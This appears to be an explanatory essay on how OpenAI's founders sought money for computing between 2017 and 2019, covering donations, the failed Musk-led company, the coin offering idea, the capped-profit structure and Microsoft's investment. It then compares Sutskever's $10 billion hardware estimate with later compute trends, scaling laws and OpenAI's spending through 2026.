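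The result fits Altman's forecast of tens of millions better than Brockman and Sutskever's forecast of "hundreds of millions". Even the total donated from 2018 to 2021 was only $86 million. But this was not a very fair test of Brockman and Sutskever's forecast, which was conditional on a determined effort. OpenAI sent Musk draft terms for its for-profit company on 31 August 2018, before the year of the donation drive was over, and donors who heard about the plan might well have decided to wait and invest instead.

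It is also unclear how committed the founders were to raising donations. Brockman and Sutskever presented ideas for increasing them to Musk in November 2017, but in his private notes from that month, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because it would be a lie if they started a for-profit three months later. OpenAI therefore raised its 2018 total while its leaders were also considering a for-profit. If they had been fully committed to raising donations, they might have raised more, perhaps even the full $100 million.

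That would have paid for about two years of spending at the 2018 rate. The $33.6 million that donors gave in 2019 would have lasted less than eight months. Donations at the 2019 level could not have sustained OpenAI even if it had stopped growing at the end of 2018, and its founders intended it to keep growing. Altman told the court that the $50 million was far less than the hundreds of millions and billions that the nonprofit's mission required.

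### Money for two years

On 17 December 2018 Altman sent Musk an update on OpenAI's work and offered to talk about fundraising. He said OpenAI should have enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively, but he preferred not to put the details in an email.

This is hard to reconcile with the accounts. Two weeks later the nonprofit had total assets of $25.9 million, or six months of spending at the 2018 rate, and it owed $23.8 million. Aggressive growth would have used up the money sooner. Altman must have been counting on money that had not yet arrived or that does not appear in the nonprofit's return. He may have had promises from investors in the planned for-profit, or from the donors who gave $33.6 million in 2019. He said in the same email that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion the following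 July.

Altman's remark suggests that he was not worried about running out of money in the next few months, though it does not show that donations were supporting OpenAI comfortably by the end of 2018. The need for a new structure therefore seems less urgent than his description of late 2017 implies. The founders wanted the new structure mainly for what they hoped to build later.

### The pledge, the donations and the $10 billion computer

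If the funders had paid the full $1 billion, OpenAI would have been very well funded by the standards of an ordinary research laboratory. The money would have lasted 19 years even at OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending.

Sutskever had in mind a computer that would cost up to $10 billion. The $133.2 million that arrived was 1.3% of that limit. The whole pledge was only 10%, and spending it all on hardware would have left nothing for researchers or electricity. The pledge could have been enough only if the computer cost a tenth of his limit or less, and he gave no reason to expect that.

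The missing money mattered a lot in the short run. With even a few hundred million dollars in the bank, OpenAI could have bought the 5,000 GPUs Sutskever wanted, replaced Musk's quarterly payments and taken its time over a new structure. But the full billion would not have changed the founders' conclusion that donations were insufficient. If hardware spending had grown about fivefold every year from $12 million, the donations OpenAI received would have run out in the third year, and the full billion in the fourth.

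## How each proposed structure was meant to raise the money, 2017–2019

Through 2018, donors never gave OpenAI more than $50 million in a year, and Sutskever thought the computer for AGI might cost almost $10 billion. Between July 2017 and July 2019, the founders considered several ways to close the gap, most of which offered funders something a charity cannot give its donors, such as shares, digital tokens or the right to sell OpenAI's technology.

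| Date | Proposal | Money | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Merger with the chip startup Cerebras | No published figure | Unclear |
| August–September 2017 | For-profit company run by Musk | $200 million to $1 billion at first | Musk, then other investors |
| From late September 2017 | Larger donation drive | Up to $150 million for 2018 | Donors |
| January 2018 | Sale of digital tokens | $10 billion | The public |
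| Autumn 2017 to early 2018 | Joining Tesla | $1 billion budget at once, by OpenAI's account | Tesla |
| March–April 2018 | Shares with returns capped at 50 times | No published figure | Hoffman and several large companies |
| March 2019 | Capped-profit company, 100 times for first investors | Billions over several years | Hoffman's foundation, Khosla Ventures and others |
| July 2019 | Microsoft investment | $1 billion, with an option for another | Microsoft |

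### Cerebras and Microsoft in the summer of 2017

In his email of 12 July 2017, Sutskever wrote that he had a "structural idea" for getting exclusive access to Cerebras's chips but preferred to explain it on a call. Cerebras was designing what Data Center Dynamics calls a wafer-scale chip, a single processor made from a whole silicon wafer. Manufacturers normally cut a wafer into many small chips.

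The next day Brockman and Musk discussed a "reverse merger", a deal in which the owners of the company that is formally bought end up controlling the combined business. A week later Sutskever was planning to negotiate terms. The deal presumably appealed to them because Cerebras, unlike OpenAI, had shares to sell, so a combined business could raise money from investors as well as get the first chips. This fits Brockman's plan of 21 July for a company doing both research and hardware from 2018. The plan's third stage was an undated "government project", so he may have expected the costs to become too high even for private investors.

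The emails in *OpenAI Email Archives* include neither a price for Cerebras nor any indication of who would have paid it. In September 2017 Sutskever had the strong impression that any purchase would go through Tesla, and he objected that Tesla had a duty to its shareholders and not to OpenAI's mission. It is unclear how far the talks got. In March 2018 Cerebras still didn't expect to have its chip ready for OpenAI to test until August, so a merger would not have helped OpenAI get the 5,000 GPUs Sutskever wanted immediately.

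Musk also asked Microsoft for more cheap computing. In June 2017 he called Nadella to request 10,000 servers with the latest chips from the GPU maker Nvidia for the Dota project, according to court exhibits that GeekWire examined. Musk thought Microsoft would probably agree, and Altman sent a formal pitch in August. But Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter." Zander thought publicity from Altman and Musk would help Azure, but he was not willing to "take a complete bath" for it. OpenAI rented its computers from Google instead. (The court document quoted by PC Gamer has Nadella agreeing to a further discount that year, perhaps on a smaller request.)

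As a charity, OpenAI could offer Microsoft little except publicity, and Microsoft had now put a limit on what that was worth.

### The company Musk would have run

In late August 2017 Zilis talked to Brockman and Sutskever about the planned for-profit and sent Musk a summary. The two men wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because they thought the data centre they needed would cost that much alone. Six weeks earlier Sutskever had asked for no more than $18 million to buy and run GPUs for a year, and Zilis did not explain the increase. She thought a first raise of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them, though she told Musk she was only passing on what she had heard.

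Musk was to lead the first round of investment and hold most of the shares it created. According to Brockman, Musk wanted 50–60% of the whole company. He would appoint four directors, the other three founders would hold three seats, and later lead investors would each get one. If the board grew to 16, Musk would have a quarter of the votes.

The founders settled on a public benefit corporation, which they called a B-corp. Such a company has shares and investors, but its charter also commits it to a public purpose. Musk's financial manager registered one on 15 September under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

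If hardware spending had grown fivefold every year, a first raise of up to $1 billion would have lasted no longer than the full pledge. But a company can sell more shares when the money runs low. If its research has gone well, new investors pay a higher price, and the existing owners give up less of the company for each dollar raised. A charity can't sell shares, so good research results help it raise money only by strengthening its appeal to donors.

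The plan failed because of a disagreement about control. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They were willing to give up equity to work with him, but they doubted his promise to give up control later. In the same email they asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Sutskever testified that Musk did not object to a for-profit but insisted on control and most of the economic interest.

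The need for money gave Musk his bargaining power in the negotiation. He was OpenAI's largest donor and the founder most likely to attract investors, and Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had kept quiet about control partly for fear of losing him. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had influenced them, so the cost of computers was not their only reason for wanting a company.

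### Another attempt with donors

After the talks collapsed, OpenAI stayed a nonprofit and planned to raise more donations. In notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in January 2026, Brockman estimated that it would need at most $150 million for 2018. He added, "Right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster." So the founders were not yet short of money for the work they could do, but they were worried about paying for the following years, and they told Musk that OpenAI would eventually need $10 billion.

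Musk did not believe donors would give anything like that. He said they would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure. He complained that he had tried hard to win over Bill Gates, who never even stopped by the office, and that Moskovitz had given money but never came in person. He said he had expected to be one donor among several but had ended up providing 70% of the cash. The tax returns and his known gifts suggest his share was about 60% for 2016 and 2017 together.

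Still, he encouraged Brockman and Sutskever to try. He said donors could have fancy titles and he did not mind if some gave only to get access to him, though these were modest rewards for a gift of $100 million. According to OpenAI, in October he had also asked for two more board seats in return for his own support, and for promises from Brockman and Sutskever to stay for some time and not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. They never agreed, partly because they doubted that the nonprofit could raise enough and did not want to be stuck in it.

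Brockman and Sutskever ranked a well-funded nonprofit second, behind a B-corp with a suitable control structure and ahead of quitting to start something of their own. The donation drive then raised about half of its $100 million target for 2018. Even at $150 million a year, OpenAI would have needed 67 years to collect $10 billion, so the founders could treat donations only as a stopgap.

### Selling tokens to the public

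In January 2018 the founders discussed raising the whole $10 billion through an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an organisation creates digital tokens and sells them to the public, usually to pay for a project it has not built yet. Kubinec (2026) recalls in *Elon Musk likes Bitcoin* that speculators poured money into ICOs in the late 2010s and that many of the projects quickly failed.

Zilis later described the plan as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", which suggests that buyers could have exchanged their tokens for time on OpenAI's future machines. But OpenAI wanted the machines for its own research, and the more tokens it sold, the more machine time it would have owed to other people.

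By OpenAI's account, Musk agreed in mid-January to the ICO and to a for-profit subsidiary that would carry it out, and told the others that they had solved the long-term funding problem. The published emails do not include that conversation. On 21 January Altman warned Musk that members of OpenAI's safety team had "a lot of concerns" about possible unintended effects. Ten days later Musk wrote that he had considered the idea and would not support it, because it would cause a massive loss of credibility for OpenAI and everyone involved. Brockman replied that their own thinking had been moving the same way. Musk told the jury at the trial that some cryptocurrencies had merit but most were scams.

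The ICO was the only proposal with a target as high as Sutskever's limit, and it might have avoided another fight over control, since tokens don't have to carry voting rights. The founders dropped it mainly to protect their reputation, without finding out whether the public would pay $10 billion.

### Karpathy's case for Tesla

Musk had been arguing for a merger with Tesla since the autumn. According to OpenAI, he said it was fortunate that the for-profit had fallen through, because it could never have raised enough money. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026) reports Zilis's testimony that a Tesla board seat for Altman was "on the table" around late 2017.

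Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher whom Musk had recruited to Tesla, gave the fullest argument for the merger in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, starting with the cost of competing. DeepMind had operating expenses of about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and he guessed that its growing staff might now cost around $500 million a year. OpenAI had spent $28.7 million in total in 2017. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had made about $20 billion in profit in 2016, so it could fund DeepMind with 2–3% of its profits even if DeepMind earned nothing.

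He then argued that OpenAI could not make up the difference with better ideas. In his view, progress came mainly from computing, data and infrastructure, while the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. If OpenAI published a better algorithm, Google could copy it almost immediately and run it on far more machines. OpenAI might even be "making things worse" by helping Google for free.

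OpenAI therefore needed an income that could grow to Google's scale. Karpathy thought a for-profit would attract plenty of investment, but building a product from nothing would take years and distract the researchers, and investors might push the company in the wrong direction. He expected a merger with Apple or Amazon to fail because their cultures were too different. Tesla, however, already had internet-connected cars with onboard computers. He thought OpenAI could help Tesla achieve full self-driving within two or three years. Tesla would then sell many more vehicles, and the revenue would pay for AI research.

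The comparison with Alphabet is the best part of this argument. It uses actual accounts, whereas Sutskever had given no calculation for his $10 billion, and it shows that OpenAI needed a large income every year in addition to one successful fundraising campaign. The part about Tesla is much weaker, and Karpathy was a Tesla employee writing to his boss when he made it. It depends on Tesla solving self-driving quickly, and Tesla did not have Google's profits to spend while it waited. Musk had joked in November that he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week, "and have you seen that company's financials?" Karpathy worried that investors would push the research in the wrong direction, but Tesla's shareholders could also have done that.

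Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman early the next morning, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". Musk wrote that the chance of Tesla acting as a counterweight to Google was small but not zero.

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that Tesla would have provided a billion-dollar budget right away and exponentially more after that. No published email from Musk contains this offer, so OpenAI's account is the only source for the amount. If the figure is right, the founders turned down about 20 times what OpenAI spent in 2018. They did so to stay independent, even though they had said they needed billions. OpenAI said that its team did not want to work at Tesla, Sutskever had said in November that he did not want Tesla to be their only strategy, and Brockman had written that they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla.

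Musk left the board on 20 February. OpenAI says he told the staff at a farewell meeting to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year.

### From capped shares to "billions per year"

By late March 2018 Altman had a new idea, which Zilis passed on to Musk. Four or five large companies would invest in OpenAI, with their return capped at 50 times their investment. The companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", presumably meaning early access to the technology. In April Altman confirmed that OpenAI would sell equity with a fixed maximum return through an unusual kind of subsidiary. He hoped to raise the first round within four to six weeks, largely from Hoffman.

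It took much longer, and OpenAI announced the new company only in March 2019. The published emails do not explain the delay. One difficulty may have been persuading outsiders that a charity should create such a company at all. In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, asked colleagues whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had paid to gather talent in an open project so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back."

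Musk was even more pessimistic about the money than he had been in 2017. On 26 December 2018 he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

OpenAI spent $51.5 million in 2018, so even $2 billion a year would have been about 40 times as much. Musk gave no calculation in the published part of the email and seems to have judged the need by what Google could spend, as Karpathy had. Altman's estimate nine days earlier that OpenAI had enough money for about two years is consistent with Musk's view, because Altman was describing how long OpenAI could keep working rather than how much it would need to beat Google.

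### How the capped-profit company worked

On 6 March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. In it, OpenAI expected to raise "many billions of dollars" in the coming years and explained why it was changing its structure: "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit." OpenAI (2019) omitted that sentence from the version it published five days later. In that version, it wrote that it would need to invest billions of dollars and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission.

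The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners put in money or work and share the profits. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. They signed agreements that OpenAI's Charter came before their financial interests. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the partnership at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

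This structure addressed the problem that had ended the talks with Musk, which was that in 2017 the person providing the money would also have run the company. Investors could now, at least in principle, get very rich without running it.

The cap limited what each investor could receive:

payout = the smaller of *V* and *m* × *I*

Here *I* is the amount invested, *V* is what the investor's stake would have paid without a cap, and *m* is the cap multiple, which was 100 for the first round. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. The nonprofit would receive anything above the cap.

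Vinod Khosla's firm, Khosla Ventures, and Hoffman's charitable foundation were among the first investors. *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Fortune interview in which Khosla said he put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The investment was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and he sent his investors a letter apologizing for how foolhardy it looked. He said Altman had "no other source" of money once Musk had gone. Khosla has a large financial stake in OpenAI and says he was not privy to its internal disputes, so he is a better witness to what investors thought than to whether donors would have given the money.

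His figures do show how high the cap was. A $50 million share of a company worth $1 billion is 5%. The cap would stop his payout at $5 billion, which is 5% of $100 billion. So it would make no difference to him until OpenAI was worth 100 times its original value, or more if later investors diluted his share. TechCrunch reported in 2019 that some people thought the company was limited "in name only". That July, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, similarly told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic".

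OpenAI defended the cap as matching the risk. If an investor expects to lose everything unless OpenAI succeeds completely, the investment needs a 1% chance of success to break even on average with a cap of 100 times, and a 2% chance with a cap of 50 times. Few investors in 2019 would have thought AGI likely, so a cap as low as five times would have been hard to sell. The founders also expected AGI to be worth far more than $100 billion. If they were right, most of the value would have gone to the nonprofit, but the cap would have made very little difference if OpenAI became only one of the world's most valuable companies.

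### Microsoft's first billion

Altman was already discussing a multibillion-dollar investment when he sent Musk the draft. On 22 July 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion. The founders had announced the same amount in 2015, from nine funders.

Microsoft got a good deal more than a share of the profits:

- an option to invest a second billion;
- the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing;
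- a commercial licence to technology OpenAI developed before AGI;
- approval rights over major decisions, including mergers, payouts to partners and changes to OpenAI's structure.

OpenAI did not disclose the cap on Microsoft's profits. It explained the licence, which let Microsoft do the selling, as a way to avoid building a product. OpenAI (2019) wrote that selling a product was the most obvious way to cover its computing costs, but that this would mean changing its focus. Karpathy had made the same objection to a for-profit in 2018.

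The approval rights came from the partnership agreement, which required partners who had contributed most of the capital to agree to major decisions. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any major decision by itself. If that percentage counted Microsoft's full $1 billion, all the other partners had put in about $176 million. That is slightly below the range Zilis had suggested for a first raise in 2017, but more than OpenAI's nonprofit received in donations from 2016 to 2021.

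So money and control were not fully separated. OpenAI's nonprofit still governed the company, and Microsoft could not give it orders, but Microsoft could now veto the nonprofit's largest decisions. Brockman told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that Microsoft was also entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it up. The power the founders had refused Musk was much greater, and they had less reason to fear that Microsoft would try to run the research.

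No published document gives the split between cash and computing credit. Kahn described the billion as a cash investment, some of which might return to Microsoft as OpenAI bought cloud services. But two people familiar with Microsoft's larger 2023 investment told Fortune (2023) that much of its value would come as Azure computing, as with the previous investment. Both descriptions could be roughly right, because OpenAI had to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft either way. Azure credit was nearly as good as cash for training networks, but OpenAI could not use it to pay researchers or buy computing from a cheaper supplier. Hood expected Microsoft to earn far more from OpenAI's Azure bills than from any capped return.

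Microsoft agreed to fund OpenAI in 2019, after refusing in 2017 and showing little interest in January 2018. Scott had complained back then that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Microsoft changed its mind partly because the new structure offered it a return, a licence and a guaranteed customer for its money. Its view of the technology had also changed. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Nadella testified that he and Scott had come to find OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives, while Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own. OpenAI might not have raised the money, even with a for-profit, if it had only had a Dota bot to show.

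In October 2019 Vanian called the billion "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI expected to need, and OpenAI soon had to raise more. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion in 2021 and another $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each new investor, and Altman said in 2021 that it was down to "single digits", according to the post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. In early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion, or seven times its money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would give up the capped-profit structure. In October 2025 it announced that Microsoft supported its conversion into a public benefit corporation, the kind of company Musk had registered for it eight years earlier (OpenAI, 2025). The restructuring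 removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. The nonprofit kept control, but Nadella acknowledged in court that Microsoft now owned more of the company than the nonprofit did, which he said was because Microsoft had taken the risk.

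## How the 2017 estimate compares with later costs, 2018–2026

In July 2017 Sutskever expected the hardware for AGI to cost less than $10 billion altogether. OpenAI spent more than that on computing in 2025 alone, and in May 2026 it expected to spend about $50 billion that year. The founders were right that they would need billions of dollars, but their figure now looks much too low. Sutskever's reasons have held up less well, because chips improved far more slowly than he predicted and most of the money went into language models, which his email barely mentioned.

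### The growth OpenAI measured in 2018

OpenAI's May 2018 post on AlexNet and its successors, which people usually call *AI and Compute*, measured how fast training runs were growing. One of OpenAI's direct counts was for a large ResNet classifier. Putting one image through it takes 11.4 billion multiply-and-add pairs, and each pair is two operations. Training takes about three times as many operations as just running the network, because the computer also has to work backwards to find the gradient. This ResNet went through 1.2 million images 128 times, so training it took

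11.4 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 128 ≈ 10¹⁹ operations

or about 0.12 petaflop/s-days.

By this measure, the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. That is roughly tenfold a year, the rate at which Sutskever had expected chips to improve. But OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

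If the largest training runs use ten times more computing each year, their cost stays about the same only if chips also get ten times better each year. If chips improve by 40% a year, the cost grows about sevenfold annually. OpenAI believed that the largest runs in 2018 used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars. Starting from $5 million, sevenfold annual growth would have pushed the cost past $10 billion by 2022, which is roughly Sutskever's figure, though he reached it for a different reason.

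Nobody kept up that pace. Carey (2018) had already asked that July, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, how long experiments could keep growing so fast. Researchers who later founded Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, studied more systems over a longer period and found that compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. OpenAI had fitted its trend to a few results, and AlphaGo Zero, near the end, was exceptionally large. For leading language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a doubling time of 5.2 months, or fivefold growth per year.

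The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, roughly 3,300 times as many as AlphaGo Zero. At the 2018 rate, the record would have grown about 170 million-fold in that time. (Laboratories now publish very little about their training runs, so newer models may have used more than Grok 4.)

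### What ten times more computing buys

In 2017 the founders had no way to calculate how much a larger run would help. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI supplied one for language models in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. When they chose the best network size for each budget, the loss followed a power law:

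*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Here *C* is the computing used for training and *C*₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop/s-days. The last column below shows the loss converted back into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Computing (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |

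Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by about 11%, so halving the loss takes about a million times more computing. The gains were small but predictable, which is very useful to someone deciding whether to pay for the next run. Small improvements in prediction also turned out to bring new abilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI published a few months later, could translate or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples. The formula doesn't predict which abilities will appear or how low the loss has to get before a system counts as AGI, so Sutskever could not have used it to work out what AGI would cost.

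Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that a laboratory with ten times more computing should make its network about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found instead that network and text should grow equally, each becoming about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but made it a quarter the size and used more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

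So laboratories had been wasting part of their budgets on networks that were too big. Correcting this did not reduce the benefit of spending more, and it made large runs more practical, because a network a quarter of the size costs about a quarter as much to run per word produced.

### The cost of a training run

OpenAI's first GPT model, published in June 2018, trained for a month on eight GPUs, which would probably have cost less than $20,000 to rent. The Dota bot that OpenAI presented the same month had used more than ten times as much computing. Two years later, GPT-3 used almost 3,800 times as much as the first GPT and about five times as much as the bot that beat the Dota world champions. The cloud provider Lambda estimated that training GPT-3 would have cost $4.6 million at the lowest rental prices.

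Estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, vary more. When asked whether it had cost $100 million, Altman said it cost more. Epoch AI estimated the final run at about $40 million, counting electricity and the share of the hardware's useful life the run used. Altman's figure may also include staff and earlier experiments.

| Model | Released | Petaflop/s-days | Estimated cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
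| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 0.96 | under $20,000 |
| GPT-3 | mid-2020 | 3,640 | $4.6 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 240,000 | $40 million, or over $100 million by Altman's account |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5.8 million | about $490 million |

Epoch AI estimated that even Grok 4 cost only $500 million to train, a twentieth of Sutskever's $10 billion figure. But his figure was for buying hardware, and a training run uses up only part of the hardware's useful life. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times its estimate for the run itself. A laboratory that rents hardware pays only for the run, but someone has to be willing to buy the hardware first.

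A data centre costs even more, since it also needs land, buildings and a power supply, and it may hold machines for many different jobs. Webrazzi's *OpenAI’ın bilgi işlem harcaması 2030’a kadar 750 milyar dolara ulaşabilir* (2026) reports that OpenAI is developing a data centre in the US state of Georgia for $20 billion, twice what Sutskever allowed for AGI.

Final training runs are also a small part of what a laboratory spends on research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and training in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments and unreleased models. In June 2017 Sutskever had written that running many experiments was much less useful than running big ones quickly, but OpenAI evidently came to think both were worth paying for.

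### OpenAI's yearly bill

Brockman testified at the 2026 trial that OpenAI's computing costs had risen from roughly $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). His 2017 figure doesn't match the nonprofit's tax return, which shows $7.9 million for cloud computing that year and $28.7 million for all expenses. Brockman may have been thinking of total spending, or valuing discounted computing at its full price. Computing costs grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year by his figures, or about 2.6 if the tax return's cloud computing figure is used for 2017.

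OpenAI's computing bill passed $10 billion in 2025, which is close to the slow version of Sutskever's timetable, in which yearly hardware spending takes eight years to reach that level. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. They show $17.2 billion of expenses to Microsoft in 2025, including $10.6 billion under research and development and $6.0 billion under cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of serving users. Some of this may not have been for computing, but OpenAI also bought computing from other suppliers.

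Forecasts for later years are much larger and keep changing. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. By July the figure was $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A July company presentation put spending on computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the categories may differ, so part of the increase might not be real. Spending $856 billion over those five years would average about $10 billion every three weeks.

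OpenAI has already promised a good deal of this money to suppliers. Its commitments include $250 billion to Microsoft, with no published schedule, and $138 billion to Amazon over eight years, according to 鲍 and 张's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*. OpenAI has also contracted with Oracle for data centres, most of them unfinished, that will draw six gigawatts of power.

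OpenAI's revenue covers only part of its costs so far. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), published in December, puts the loss at about $13.5 billion with stock-based pay included. OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

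Investors cover the difference, and some of them are also suppliers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese technology investor SoftBank.

### Language models instead of simulated worlds

Sutskever had expected AGI to come from self-play, which needs a lot of computers to generate experience. The GPT models instead learned from text people had already written, and needed a lot of computers because larger networks trained on more text kept getting better.

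The founders therefore reached a correct conclusion partly through an argument that OpenAI later set aside. This was not pure luck, because Sutskever's more general belief, that neural networks would keep improving with enough hardware, applied to language as well as to games. OpenAI also later returned to trial and error with o1, a language model released in September 2024 that had learned by reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering. But this kind of training doesn't need an opponent, because a computer can check the answers to problems in mathematics or programming.

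The email also left out customers. Most of the computing for a Dota bot is done during training, while a chatbot uses more every time somebody asks it a question. In 2018, *AI and Compute* came closer to describing OpenAI's later business. It noted that most neural network computing already went into running networks rather than training them, so companies could afford much larger fleets of chips than training alone would justify.

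Some of the later spending is thus the cost of running a popular product, and it would be unfair to count all of it against a forecast about building AGI. But the forecast was too low even without those costs, since the research and development payments to Microsoft alone came to more than $10 billion in 2025.

### Cheaper models and bigger bills

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known evidence that good models can be cheap. It reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, about 18 times as much, yet V3 did better than GPT-4 on most tests.

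DeepSeek said the $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded the price of the machines. The run used 2,048 GPUs, which would cost about $60 million at around $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $1 billion on servers in total. So $5.6 million is probably a fair estimate of the cost of one successful run, but far less than it costs to set up a laboratory that can do one.

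V3 was also part of a longer trend toward needing less computing for the same performance. OpenAI found in 2020 that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computing than it had in 2012. For language models, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $12 million to match two years later.

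Laboratories have used these savings to train better models, and their total spending has kept rising. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that OpenAI's computing spending was tripling every year. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a new method makes training ten times cheaper, a laboratory can match last year's model for a tenth of the price or spend the same money on a better one. A laboratory that only matches last year's model falls behind any competitor that trains a better one.

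The cost therefore depends heavily on wanting to be first. A laboratory content to be a year or two behind could have spent far less. In his July email, Sutskever listed having "the best AI results each year" among the things OpenAI had to do.

Spending cannot triple every year for much longer. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing because they still use only part of it. Once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as the industry can build more, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

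### How Sutskever's predictions turned out

OpenAI published emails from June and July 2017 in which Sutskever made enough dated predictions to give some idea of his judgement. One was about adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that fool an image classifier.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples completely solved | August 2017 | Wrong; still unsolved |
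| Robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or spins Chinese balls | December 2017 | Cube solved in October 2019 |
| Robotics completely solved | July 2020 | Wrong; still unsolved |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Late; AI systems were doing this by 2026 |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | About five years late |
| Convincing chatbots, but none that passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right |
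| Chips ten times faster every year | 2021–2022 | Wrong by a factor of thousands |
| AGI | 2023–2025 | No system clearly met OpenAI's definition |
| AGI hardware for under $10 billion | No date | Probably too low |

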